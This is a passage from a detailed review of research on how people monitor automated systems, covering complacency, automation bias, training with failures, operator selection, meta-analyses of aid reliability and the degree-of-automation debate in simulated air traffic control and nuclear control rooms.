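| Rapid eye movements (saccades) | 10% fewer | No clear change |
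| Fixations (pauses of the gaze) | 9% fewer | No clear change |
| Fixation duration | 3% longer | 6% shorter |
| Blinks | 17% fewer | 64% more |
| Blink duration | No clear change | 22% longer |

After a long wait, people moved their eyes less and responded more slowly. Later in the session they blinked more often and for longer, a common sign of fatigue, but did not respond more slowly. A short break halfway through may have helped. They judged about 90% of changes correctly, and neither the wait nor the time on task clearly affected their accuracy.

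The two patterns differ enough to suggest two states, but nobody asked the volunteers what they were thinking, so "disengagement" is an interpretation. The task also required them to remember the direction of the last change. This may have been harder to recall after 92 seconds, which would slow their responses even if they had watched the display closely throughout. Memory is a less obvious explanation for the changes in eye movements.

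A bigger limitation for studying missed failures is that Ficarella and colleagues left out the trials in which people gave no response, about 10% of the total. These probably include the changes that people missed, so the analysis concerns how quickly people responded to changes they had noticed.

The researchers also tested whether eye movements before a change could predict if the response would be fast or slow. The best predictions were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An alarm based on these predictions would be wrong almost as often as it was right, and operators tend to stop responding to such alarms.

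### Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional account

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of where people direct their attention. In their account, conditions such as consistently reliable automation, competing tasks, fatigue and the person's general attitude to technology first make a person inclined to leave the automation unchecked. The person then pays less attention to the automated task, or to information that could show an aid's advice to be wrong. They may look less often, or look without taking in what is there. As long as the automation works, nothing bad happens, and the person becomes more inclined to leave it unchecked. If it fails, the person may miss the failure or follow wrong advice. A failure with obvious consequences makes the person more careful again.

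Gaze data best support the middle step of this account, that people look less at what the automation is handling. The Toronto participants whose automation had constant high reliability looked at the gauges less, and people who looked less caught fewer failures. Gouraud and colleagues cite Metzger and Parasuraman among several studies in which people looked less at the original information when they had automation than when they did the task by hand. The reduced looking very likely contributed to the misses, since it is hard to notice a fault without looking at it. These studies don't prove that link, however, because a less motivated person might both look less and respond less.

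The evidence is mixed on whether the reliability of automation affects how much people look at it. Reliability made a difference in Toronto, where each person had one automated task. It made almost no difference in the study by Foroughi and colleagues, whose participants divided their gaze about equally among three displays of different reliability.

Looking without taking things in is harder to confirm, because an eye tracker records where the eyes point, not what the person understands. Researchers have to infer it from cases where someone looks at a failure and doesn't respond, as Victor's drivers did. Even then, the person may have noticed the problem and decided to wait.

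Eye-movement studies give little support to the idea that people check automation less the longer it runs without failing. In the Toronto study, the gaps between looks grew for half an hour and then shrank, but the automation failed about every five minutes, so people had frequent reminders to be careful. In Foroughi's study of near-perfect automation, trust rose among people who had missed the failures, as the idea predicts, but that doesn't show that they looked less. A proper test would have to track people's gaze over weeks of using very reliable automation.

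## Experiments on training, task design and operator selection

Researchers told most of the volunteers in the experiments described so far that the automation could fail, but many still missed its failures. Researchers have therefore tried stronger measures, such as letting people practise with automation that fails, changing how people and machines share the work, and testing to find people who monitor well.

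### Warnings and first-hand experience

Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in Berlin ran several experiments on whether people learn more from experiencing automation failures than from hearing about them. Engineering students looked after a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and suggested a repair. The students also had two smaller tasks, which kept them busy throughout.

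To check a diagnosis, a student had to click on tank levels, flow rates or graphs, each of which appeared for ten seconds. The researchers had worked out which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could compare those with the readings each student clicked on. This is close to the standard that Moray and Inagaki had asked for.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested 23 students who had been trained for four hours to find faults by hand. On another day, the students practised with a diagnostic aid for an hour. All were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten practice faults. These students recorded every fault they found and got feedback every 20 minutes, so they learned of any failure they had overlooked.

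The test lasted 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned and met misses in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
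| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The effect on the first missed fault is one of the largest in this literature, but it is based on very few people. The percentages are consistent with 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. By the second missed fault, the groups performed almost equally, presumably because the students who had overlooked the first one found out when the system reached a critical state. The practice therefore helped only with the first failure, although very reliable equipment may never fail a second time.

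Practice with missed faults did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. Both groups opened only about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. On earlier faults, the students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

In a similar experiment with 24 people, also published by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in 2008, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during practice. The pattern was the reverse of the previous experiment's, as people who had met wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but did not open more readings while the aid was silent. Five participants (21%) followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. If the two groups were equal in size, the difference between them would have been statistically significant only if all five were in the same group, so the experiment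 is much better evidence about how practice affected checking than about how it affected errors.

People thus became more careful about the particular function that had failed. This seems to conflict with Foroughi and colleagues' finding that people trust or distrust a system as a whole. But Foroughi's participants watched three displays that did similar work at the same time. It is probably easier to hold separate opinions about an alarm and a diagnosis, which are different jobs that matter at different moments.

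Sauer and colleagues tested whether the effects of such training last a week. In their 2016 experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated industrial process. The automation was fully reliable for some, missed faults for others, and misdiagnosed faults for the rest. In a three-hour test a week later, everyone encountered both a missed fault and a wrong diagnosis. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept the wrong diagnosis. Overall, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did. The training had also given the groups different levels of trust in the automation, but these differences disappeared during the test.

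Three experiments therefore suggest that practice with one kind of failure does not prepare people for another. All three used simulated process control, and the two from Berlin had only about 12 people per group. Even so, the three experiments make a fairly clear case for training people on every kind of failure that designers can foresee. That training probably wouldn't help much with failures nobody foresaw.

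### How long the effect of one failure lasts

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used the same life-support simulation with 88 students. For half of them, the aid misdiagnosed the very first fault of the session. For the other half, it started out perfect. The aid then gave either 5 correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours before it was wrong at the end. This table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis:

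| Correct diagnoses just before the error | Aid never wrong before | Aid wrong once before |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 (two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Manzey and colleagues found the difference between the totals statistically significant (p < 0.03). An exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives p = 0.049, so one more error in the experienced group would have made the result nonsignificant.

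Nearly all of the benefit came from the half-hour sessions. After two hours, the groups differed by one student. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but with 22 students in each group they could easily have missed a real effect. The errors alone therefore fit either a benefit that lasts for hours or one that mostly wears off within two hours.

The students' clicks are better evidence that the effect lasted. In the two-hour sessions, students who had experienced an early failure opened 97% of the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and the difference did not shrink. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking even then. People's stated trust is therefore a poor guide to whether they need retraining. However, the sessions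 lasted only two hours, and an operator may work for months between failures.

In an earlier experiment in the same article, a warning alone did not stop many students from following a wrong diagnosis. The researchers warned 42 students to check each of the aid's diagnoses before ordering a repair. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students (43%) followed it. Of 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

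Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong advice had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, but those who followed the advice spent no longer than usual. The second experiment explored this further by stopping the simulation as soon as a student responded to the last diagnosis and asking what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice this time, six had not checked everything. Four others had checked everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, when it had been much lower.

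Instructions to check more would not help those four, who had already opened every reading. Requiring people to write down a reading before they see the aid's diagnosis might help more, though the Berlin experiments did not test this.

These four Berlin experiments used much the same simulation, but the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 12.5% to 74%. Some of this variation is probably because some wrong diagnoses were harder to recognise than others. Comparisons between groups within one experiment are much more trustworthy than any single rate.

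### Lessons about bias and longer practice

In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught people about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced commission errors (following wrong advice) but not omission errors.

One plausible reason is that a recommendation from the aid, even a wrong one, reminds the person to recall the lesson and check. If the aid stays silent, the person has to remember to check at intervals without a prompt. The Berlin students who had experienced missed faults managed this for at least the first part of a 100-minute test. Experience of failures may therefore be the better training for silent failures, although no experiment described here compares the two methods directly.

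More practice with automation does not necessarily give people more experience of its failures. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 nonpilots ten minutes of manual practice, then 30 or 60 minutes of training with automated gauges of low, moderate or high reliability. High, constant reliability increased complacency. People who spend an extra half hour with a machine that nearly always works may mainly learn that they don't need to check it, so there is little reason to expect longer training of this kind to help. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise conclude in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that simple practice cannot overcome complacency.

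The review also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. If "prevent" means "eliminate", this is compatible with Manzey's later article, which recommends exposure to failures as a countermeasure. In the 2012 experiment, two of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail still followed its next wrong diagnosis.

### Returning the task to the person

Another approach is to interrupt the automation. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people watch automated engine gauges for three 30-minute sessions while doing the tracking and fuel tasks by hand. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes and then gave them back to the automation. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did this. The control groups' gauges stayed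 automated throughout.

All groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes, probably close to the 35% that Parasuraman's team had found over the same period in an earlier experiment. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups that had taken over the gauges detected significantly more failures. Only 40 minutes remained after the gauges went back to the automation, ten in the second session and 30 in the third, so the experiment could not have shown a benefit lasting longer than that.

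Parasuraman and colleagues had good control groups, but those groups had no interruption of any kind. The ten minutes may have helped because people practised finding faults, or because they met many faults in a short time (16 malfunctions, at the rate of the team's earlier experiments). Or the change itself may have broken a routine, as changes in reliability seem to have done in the team's 1993 experiment. Only the first two explanations require people to do the gauge task themselves. If the third is right, a simpler interruption might work as well.

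Returning the task only to people who monitor poorly would spare everyone else the extra work. But this requires a count of the failures each person has missed. Experimenters have that count because they planned the failures. A real system would not have a full count, because it cannot detect all its own failures. It would need some other sign that a person had stopped monitoring properly.

### Automation that responds to brain activity

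Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, tried using electrical activity from the scalp as that sign. Forty students did the usual three tasks, with the gauges always automated. A computer switched the joystick task between manual and automatic control, depending on how engaged the student seemed to be. It calculated engagement from the strength of fast brain waves (beta) compared with slower ones (alpha and theta):

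Engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

The computer updated this value every two seconds, using the last 20 seconds of recording. The baseline was each student's average during a 20-minute practice session. Half of the students controlled the switching through their own brain activity. Each of the others received the same sequence of switches as one of these students, regardless of their own brain activity. The two groups therefore had the same amount of manual work, and any difference between them had to come from the timing of the switches.

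Over three 15-minute trials, students whose own brain activity controlled the switching detected 87% of the failures, and the others detected 77%. The difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, based on the 36 students whose results the researchers used, runs from about 8 percentage points worse to about 27 points better. The experiment was too small to show whether the system is very useful or slightly harmful.

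In a second experiment with 40 other students, one group could press the space bar to automate the joystick task for ten seconds. They detected 89% of failures, compared with 82% for students who received the same switches without choosing them, and this difference was not significant either. The students who could press the key also had to decide when to ask for help. They managed their fuel significantly worse and rated their workload at 73 out of 100, compared with 61 in the other group.

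The automation's reliability had a clearer effect on detection than control over the switching did. In the second experiment, students detected 80% of failures when the automation missed 10% of malfunctions and 91% when it missed 35%.

In both experiments, every participant's joystick task switched between manual and automatic control, so neither experiment tested whether switching is better than leaving the task manual. The researchers also never returned control of the gauges to the students. Parasuraman and colleagues did return the monitored task to their participants, so these results neither support nor contradict theirs.

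### Inserted test signals

Airport security checks whether screeners are still watching by using software that adds pictures of weapons to some X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener which ones were tests. Automated gauges could similarly display an occasional artificial fault. Because the system records when each test began, it can measure the person's detection rate, which would also settle who should take the task back.

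People also have more reason to look when there are test signals, because they are more likely to find something each time. Older research suggests this should help, since both extra signals and feedback reduced the vigilance decrement.

But more signals are unlikely to be enough by themselves. Parasuraman's constant-reliability groups had at least 12 failures an hour and still missed about two-thirds of them. They got no message when they missed one, whereas a test system can alert people to a miss immediately. If test signals work for automated systems, much of the benefit may come from this feedback.

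Frequent signals also make people more likely to report signals that aren't there, as Baddeley and Colquhoun found with their rows of disks. A false report in baggage screening usually means a second look at a bag, but in a control room it could lead someone to shut down healthy equipment. An operator might also mistake a real fault for a test and respond too slowly. And a good score on artificial faults is weak evidence of how well someone will detect failures that look different, just as practice with missed faults did not prepare the Berlin students for wrong diagnoses.

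### A second person

Two people who watch independently should miss far fewer failures than one. In Skitka's 1999 experiment, students missed 41% of the events that the aid did not announce. If two such students monitored the same events and their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same event 17% of the time (0.41 × 0.41).

The results for real pairs were much worse. In the 2000 study, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to overlook unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. The same group's parallel studies of students and pilots had similar results, despite changes to the display and explicit training to verify the automation. More than one study therefore supports the finding that a second person is not a dependable safeguard, though all of the evidence comes from one group of researchers.

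This could happen in two ways. Both people may overlook the same events because they trust the same aid and look away at the same times, or each may watch less carefully because someone else is watching too. If each member of a pair missed 64% of events independently, the pair would miss 41% (0.64 × 0.64), the same percentage as one person who worked alone and took full responsibility.

Giving the second person a separate source of information should help if the same aid is misleading both crew members, while making each person individually responsible for certain instruments should help if they are relying on each other. To find out which is happening, researchers would need to record what each crew member checked, as the Berlin experiments did for people working alone.

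### Questionnaires on complacency

If some people are better monitors than others, employers could select them for the job. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale for this purpose in 1993. It has 20 items, and people rate how far they agree with statements about everyday automation, such as that they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. People tend to get similar scores when they take it again (a correlation of 0.90, according to Bailey and colleagues). The scale therefore measures something stable, but it could do so without predicting who will miss failures.

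The first test of that was *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, by the same three researchers. It compared 24 nonpilots' scores on the scale and on other questionnaires with how well they detected automation failures. Prinzel describes the relationship between complacency potential and poor monitoring as modest. With 24 people, a correlation must be at least 0.40 to be statistically significant, and a correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.69.

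Bailey and colleagues also gave the scale to the students in both of their experiments and divided them into high and low scorers. In the experiment with brain recordings, high scorers remembered fewer of the instrument readings when the screen went blank (55%, compared with 73% for low scorers). The difference appeared mainly among students who did not control the switching. But the researchers reported no significant effect of the scores on detection of automation failures in either experiment. The scale may therefore better predict how much people take in from the rest of the display than whether they catch failures.

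In *Examination of automation-induced complacency and individual difference variates*, Prinzel (2001) studied three personal traits, including complacency potential, in 40 students. In a master's thesis, *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, DeVries (2001) concluded that personality influences whether people become complacent. DeVries also co-authored Prinzel's report, and the two papers probably describe the same students, so they should not count as two independent confirmations.

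Selecting operators for self-confidence might also reduce complacency, but it could introduce other problems. In a later study, Prinzel found that people who were confident in their own monitoring were less prone to complacency. However, they were more limited in how they used automation to manage their workload, and more prone to other lapses such as daydreaming or focusing too narrowly.

Merritt and colleagues criticised the 1993 scale for asking mainly about trust, when more recent theories treat complacency as a matter of attention. Some of its items also referred to video recorders and library card catalogs. Their replacement has ten items, many of which ask about using or monitoring automation when busy with other tasks. They tested it on 475 people recruited online, and the items formed two groups, one on using automation to reduce workload and one on monitoring.

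They then described hypothetical situations and asked people how often they would check the automation. Only the monitoring items, not the workload items or the 1993 scale, significantly predicted the answers. The correlation was −0.42, meaning that people with more favorable attitudes to monitoring said they would check more.

This is weak evidence about real monitoring, as Merritt and colleagues recognise. People who say that monitoring is important are likely to say a few minutes later that they would do it, and nobody observed whether they did. Job applicants could also answer dishonestly, since they could easily guess that an employer wants people who check.

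Even a valid questionnaire would improve detection only moderately. If the correlation between its scores and actual detection rates were as strong as 0.42, and individual detection rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, hiring the better-scoring half of the applicants would raise the average detection rate by about 7 points (0.42 × 0.80 × 20, where 0.80 is how far the top half's average score lies above the overall average, in standard deviations). This could be worthwhile because a questionnaire costs almost nothing, but operators would still miss most of the failures they miss now.

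### Manual skill

A test of ability is much harder to fake than a questionnaire about attitudes. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, first asked participants to judge whether pairs of aircraft were on a collision course, that is, whether both would reach the point where their paths crossed at about the same time. The same participants then supervised automation that partly or completely detected and resolved conflicts for them in simulated air traffic control.

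When the automation failed, people who had done better in the manual test intervened faster and more accurately. This may be partly because they recognized conflicts between aircraft sooner and so could check more pairs in the same time. Or they may have been more motivated or attentive in both tasks, in which case training people in manual conflict detection would help less than selecting those who already have the skill.

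Much of the variation in how well people intervened was unrelated to manual skill. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that other mental abilities matter for supervising automation. This makes sense, because the manual test presented every pair of aircraft for a decision, while a supervisor has to decide which pairs to look at and when, so even someone very good at recognising conflicts may not be looking when one develops.

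## Pooled analyses and the effect of automating more of a task

Many of the experiments described so far had too few people to detect anything but large effects, and pooling their results can help. An experiment with 20 people in each group will usually fail to detect a 16-percentage-point increase in the share of people who notice a single failure. Eight such experiments together have 160 people in each group, which is enough to detect that increase if they all tested much the same thing.

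Experiments often differ in task as well as reliability, so pooling their results can mislead readers about how reliability affects monitoring. Parasuraman's volunteers, who had other tasks to do and ten seconds to respond, caught about a third of the failures of automation that was at most 87.5% reliable. Thackray and Touchstone's students, who had 90 seconds and no separate task, caught most of the conflicts that a 92% reliable alert missed. Plotted together, these results would suggest that people monitor more reliable automation better, but most experiments that changed the reliability and kept the task the same found either the opposite or no clear difference.

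A pooled average also depends on which outcomes the analyst combines. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation, which changes how much of the work it does as the task goes on. It reports a modest benefit for "safety and failure management" of about 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). But this category combines detecting critical events, recovering from failures, and scores for how well people understood the situation. Some comparisons were with fixed automation and others with manual work. The average therefore can't show whether adaptive automation helps people notice failures.

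### How reliable an aid has to be

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon tried to find out how unreliable an automated aid can be before people do better without it. They collected 16 studies, with 35 comparisons between people who had an imperfect aid and people who had none. In every study, people could see all the raw information and knew that the aid made mistakes.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe Wickens and Dixon's method in *Separation Management*. Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant. A few comparisons scored +2 or −2 because people did significantly better or worse at one level of reliability than at another that itself differed from having no aid. They then fitted a straight line to the scores against the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero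 at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), so an aid below about 70% was more likely to do harm than good.

Scores like these depend on the size of each study, because a large benefit may not reach significance with ten people and a trivial one may do so with a thousand. Rein and colleagues, who were working for the FAA, repeated the analysis with the size of each effect in standard deviations, d. They kept nine of the 16 studies and added three. Among those they dropped were the 1993 experiments by Parasuraman's team and Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment, because neither had a comparable enough condition without automation. The line through their 34 comparisons was

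d = 7.11R − 4.64

where R is the reliability as a proportion. It crosses zero at R = 0.65, close to the earlier figure. But the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability accounted for only 24% of the variation in the effects.

The agreement between 70% and 65% is also less reassuring than it looks, because all nine negative effects came from two studies that the same research group ran with very similar tasks. One of the two was Dixon and Wickens's drone experiments. Without these two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a threshold, because none of the other ten found that an aid did harm.

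In both of those studies, the harm was to the participants' secondary tasks. This fits the multi-task experiments, in which people missed failures mostly when they had other work to do. For someone with only one task, even a poor aid may be useful. In one visual search experiment, an aid that was 67% reliable improved performance by about three standard deviations. An aid with the same reliability made almost no difference to certified air traffic controllers in another experiment. The 70% figure is therefore best treated as a rough warning about aids for busy people, based on a narrow set of tasks.

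It can also be hard to say how reliable an aid is. In one of the pooled experiments, the aid missed 60% of the signals, and 60% of its alerts were wrong. It still counted as 95% reliable because signals were so rare that giving no alert was nearly always correct.

The FAA had this problem with its Conflict Probe, software that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether it was accurate enough to show on controllers' main radar display. Its reliability was above the whole confidence interval for the threshold if they counted every pair of aircraft that it correctly ignored as a success, and below the whole interval if they left those pairs out. Readers therefore need to know which events were counted to interpret a claim that an aid is 90% reliable.

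### Automating more of the task

The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, regardless of how reliably it does it. Researchers usually divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, automation might point out abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a drug and give it through a pump. The degree of automation rises when the machine takes over later stages or does more within a stage.

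Researchers call the usual prediction the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but leave people worse off when it fails. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested this by pooling 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. (This was separate from the alarm experiment that Onnasch published in the same year.)

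Few of the original articles reported effect sizes, so the researchers worked with ranks. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, and gave conditions a tied rank if their results did not differ significantly. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, using a correlation called Kendall's tau that runs from −1 to 1, and averaged it across experiments:

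| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on the automated task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | < 0.001 |
| Performance on the same task after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Performance on other tasks while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
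| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on in the system) | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

The evidence for the benefit of more automation is strong, but the evidence that it worsens performance after a breakdown is weaker, because the researchers used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06 for this effect. More automation worsened performance after a breakdown in five of the nine experiments, had little or no relationship to it in three, and improved it in one.

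These correlations are also of little use for estimating how often people notice a failure. Experimenters measured performance after a breakdown by removing the automation completely and observing how well people did the task by hand. Someone who noticed the breakdown immediately could still do badly from lack of practice. The researchers counted overlooked failures and acceptance of wrong advice as signs of poor situation awareness, and combined them with direct tests and questionnaires.

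The 2014 analysis is best known for concluding that breakdowns harm performance much more when automation chooses actions than when it only analyses information. In the experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Six experiments made the comparison, but judging by the individual results, only two of them, both from Manzey's group in Berlin, measured performance after a breakdown. The common advice to keep people involved in choosing actions may still be right, but two experiments from one laboratory are weak evidence for it.

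### Licensed operators in nuclear control rooms

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accepted that the lack of professional operators was an obvious drawback. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning questioned why designers should rely on a model whose predictions have so little support in complex work.

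They could test it with a 2002 experiment from the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme. Eight crews of licensed operators worked through realistic test procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator. Each crew used four versions of a computer system that helped with the procedures, one manual and three increasingly automated. In each scenario, a valve in the simulated plant failed to close.

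Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report that more automation did not significantly affect workload or how well the crews dealt with the failure. Situation awareness rose with more automation, although the lumberjack effect predicts that it would fall. They conclude that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

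Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their main objection was that the valve failed but the procedure system kept working. A better support system may well help operators deal with a fault in the plant, but the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the support system itself stops or gives wrong instructions, which the crews never faced.

They also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators to rate how important plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators' own opinions fitted the prediction. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) shows that operators reported significantly more difficulty keeping up with the procedure at higher degrees of automation, and gave significantly different ratings of how well they and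 the automation worked together. Experienced operators' opinions deserve some weight, though people can feel out of touch and still respond in time.

Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that eight crews may be too few. Suppose the effect of automation on response time varied among crews with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions only if the true average difference was about 23 seconds or more. A smaller delay could still matter in a control room. Repeating the same type of fault in all four scenarios also made a difference harder to detect, because crews that had already seen one stuck valve would hardly be surprised by another.

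Their last objection was that the study did not measure routine performance, which is half of the predicted trade-off. An earlier experiment in a French simulator had measured it. Participants worked more efficiently with automated procedures, and automation had no significant effect on workload, situation awareness or performance when the automation failed. But they worked alone, and most were engineers. A summary table in the same 2018 presentation lists them as licensed operators instead.

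In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the five criticisms and stood by their sceptical conclusion. They could also point to other realistic studies that did not find the predicted harm, including Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment with air traffic controllers. The pooled analysis gave that study a correlation of zero for performance after a failure because the difference was not significant, although controllers tended to do better by hand than with the unreliable aid (p = 0.14). Another of the realistic studies had only six participants. Zeros from small studies are weak evidence against the lumberjack effect, and the two strong correlations in its favour are also weak evidence because they come from one laboratory.

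Jamieson and Skraaning's more troubling finding was that the degree of automation in a power plant is hard to measure. In a 1998 experiment, three experts had sorted six realistic plant scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce this sorting by counting how many automatic controllers, protections and programs were active in each scenario, and for how long. They could get almost any ranking by changing the formula. A laboratory can compare an aid that only diagnoses with one that also acts, but a power plant has hundreds of automatic functions that start and stop as the work changes.

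### What counts as an automation failure

The argument over the valve led to a broader one about how to classify automation failures. Skraaning and Jamieson's classification, which van Paassen and colleagues summarised, also includes cases where the automation works as designed but something it depends on does not, such as a sensor that sends it false readings. The 2024 journal issue that discussed the classification included 15 commentaries.

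This broader definition makes the nuclear experiment more relevant, because operators of real plants often have to deal with faulty equipment while their software works normally. But it does not answer the objection from Wickens and colleagues, because whether crews notice a stuck valve while the procedure system guides them correctly may not predict whether they notice that the system has skipped a step.

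Chiou doubted that a classification would directly improve understanding of how to prevent failures, but thought it could help people identify hazards when testing a system. Kanaan and Donmez applied the classification to research on automated driving and found only two studies in which the failure came from something the automation depended on, so pooling more of the existing driving studies would reveal very little about such failures.

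### Two larger experiments

Two recent air traffic control experiments at the University of Western Australia had enough participants to test the prediction properly, though none were professional controllers. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students managed simulated traffic for three half-hour sessions. Half of them had an aid that highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and they decided which pairs would come too close. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts by moving one of the aircraft to a new altitude. In both groups, the automation handled 24 of the 30 conflicts and failed on the same six.

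Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that it missed. The share of these conflicts they resolved did not differ significantly (p = 0.14), and the difference was only about a fifth of a standard deviation, so more automation mainly delayed their responses. These times cover only resolved conflicts, so they exclude students who never noticed the conflict. Students with the highlighting aid also intervened more often when a pair was not going to conflict, perhaps because the aid highlighted near-misses too.

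Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust. They were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload or fatigue had been higher than usual for them, and more likely when their trust had been higher than usual. This counts against the simple account that trust makes people stop checking. However, an earlier experiment by the same group had found that rising trust slowed people down, a result Griffiths and colleagues did not replicate.

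In the other 2025 experiment, by Bowden and colleagues, 192 people met only one failure each. The aids were similar, but some participants had both together, so that one aid highlighted conflicts and the other resolved them. This table compares each group with people who had only the resolving aid:

| Aid | What failed | Miss rate compared with the resolving aid alone |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |
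| Both | Resolving only | 8 points lower |
| Both | Highlighting and resolving | 15 points higher |

The 42-point difference is the opposite of the usual prediction, because people were much worse at catching the failure of the aid that did less of the task. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 48 people and the 95% confidence interval extends at most about 20 points in each direction, so chance is a poor explanation. The 15-point difference is much less certain, and the 8-point difference amounts to about four people. When the highlighting still worked, though, people with both aids also found the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people with only the resolving aid.

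Bowden and colleagues suggest that people relied on the highlighting to tell them where to look, much as people trust that nothing is wrong while an alarm is silent. People whose automation resolves conflicts get no such guidance and may scan all the aircraft.

It is less clear why Griffiths and colleagues did not find the same thing. Their students encountered six failures, so they had several chances to learn that the highlighting was incomplete, while participants in the other experiment had none. A first-failure effect could explain much of the difference, but the experiments would need to match in other respects to show this. When a design combines the two aids, highlighting can help people catch a failure of the resolving function if the two fail independently, but it may do harm if the same bad data can disable both.

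### How many failures go undetected

A higher miss rate does not necessarily make a system less safe, because the automation may also fail less often. The number that matters is

undetected failures = failures × miss rate

Suppose automation fails 100 times a year and the people monitoring it miss 20% of the failures, so 20 go undetected. Engineers then reduce the failures to 10 a year. Because failures are now rarer, people miss 66% of them, which is the share of participants who overlooked the automation miss in Foroughi and colleagues' study of near-perfect automation. Undetected failures still fall from 20 to about 7 a year.

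The total rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the number of failures shrinks:

| Failures before and after | Miss rate before and after | Undetected failures before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 10 | 20% and 66% | 20 and 6.6 |
| 100 and 30 | 20% and 66% | 20 and 19.8 |
| 100 and 50 | 20% and 66% | 20 and 33 |
| 100 and 10 | 5% and 66% | 5 and 6.6 |

If people initially miss 20% of failures, a tenfold improvement in reliability always reduces the number missed, because even if they missed all ten remaining failures, that would be fewer than the 20 they missed before. Halving the number of failures, however, could increase the number missed. So could a tenfold improvement in a system that people had been monitoring very well, as in the last row.

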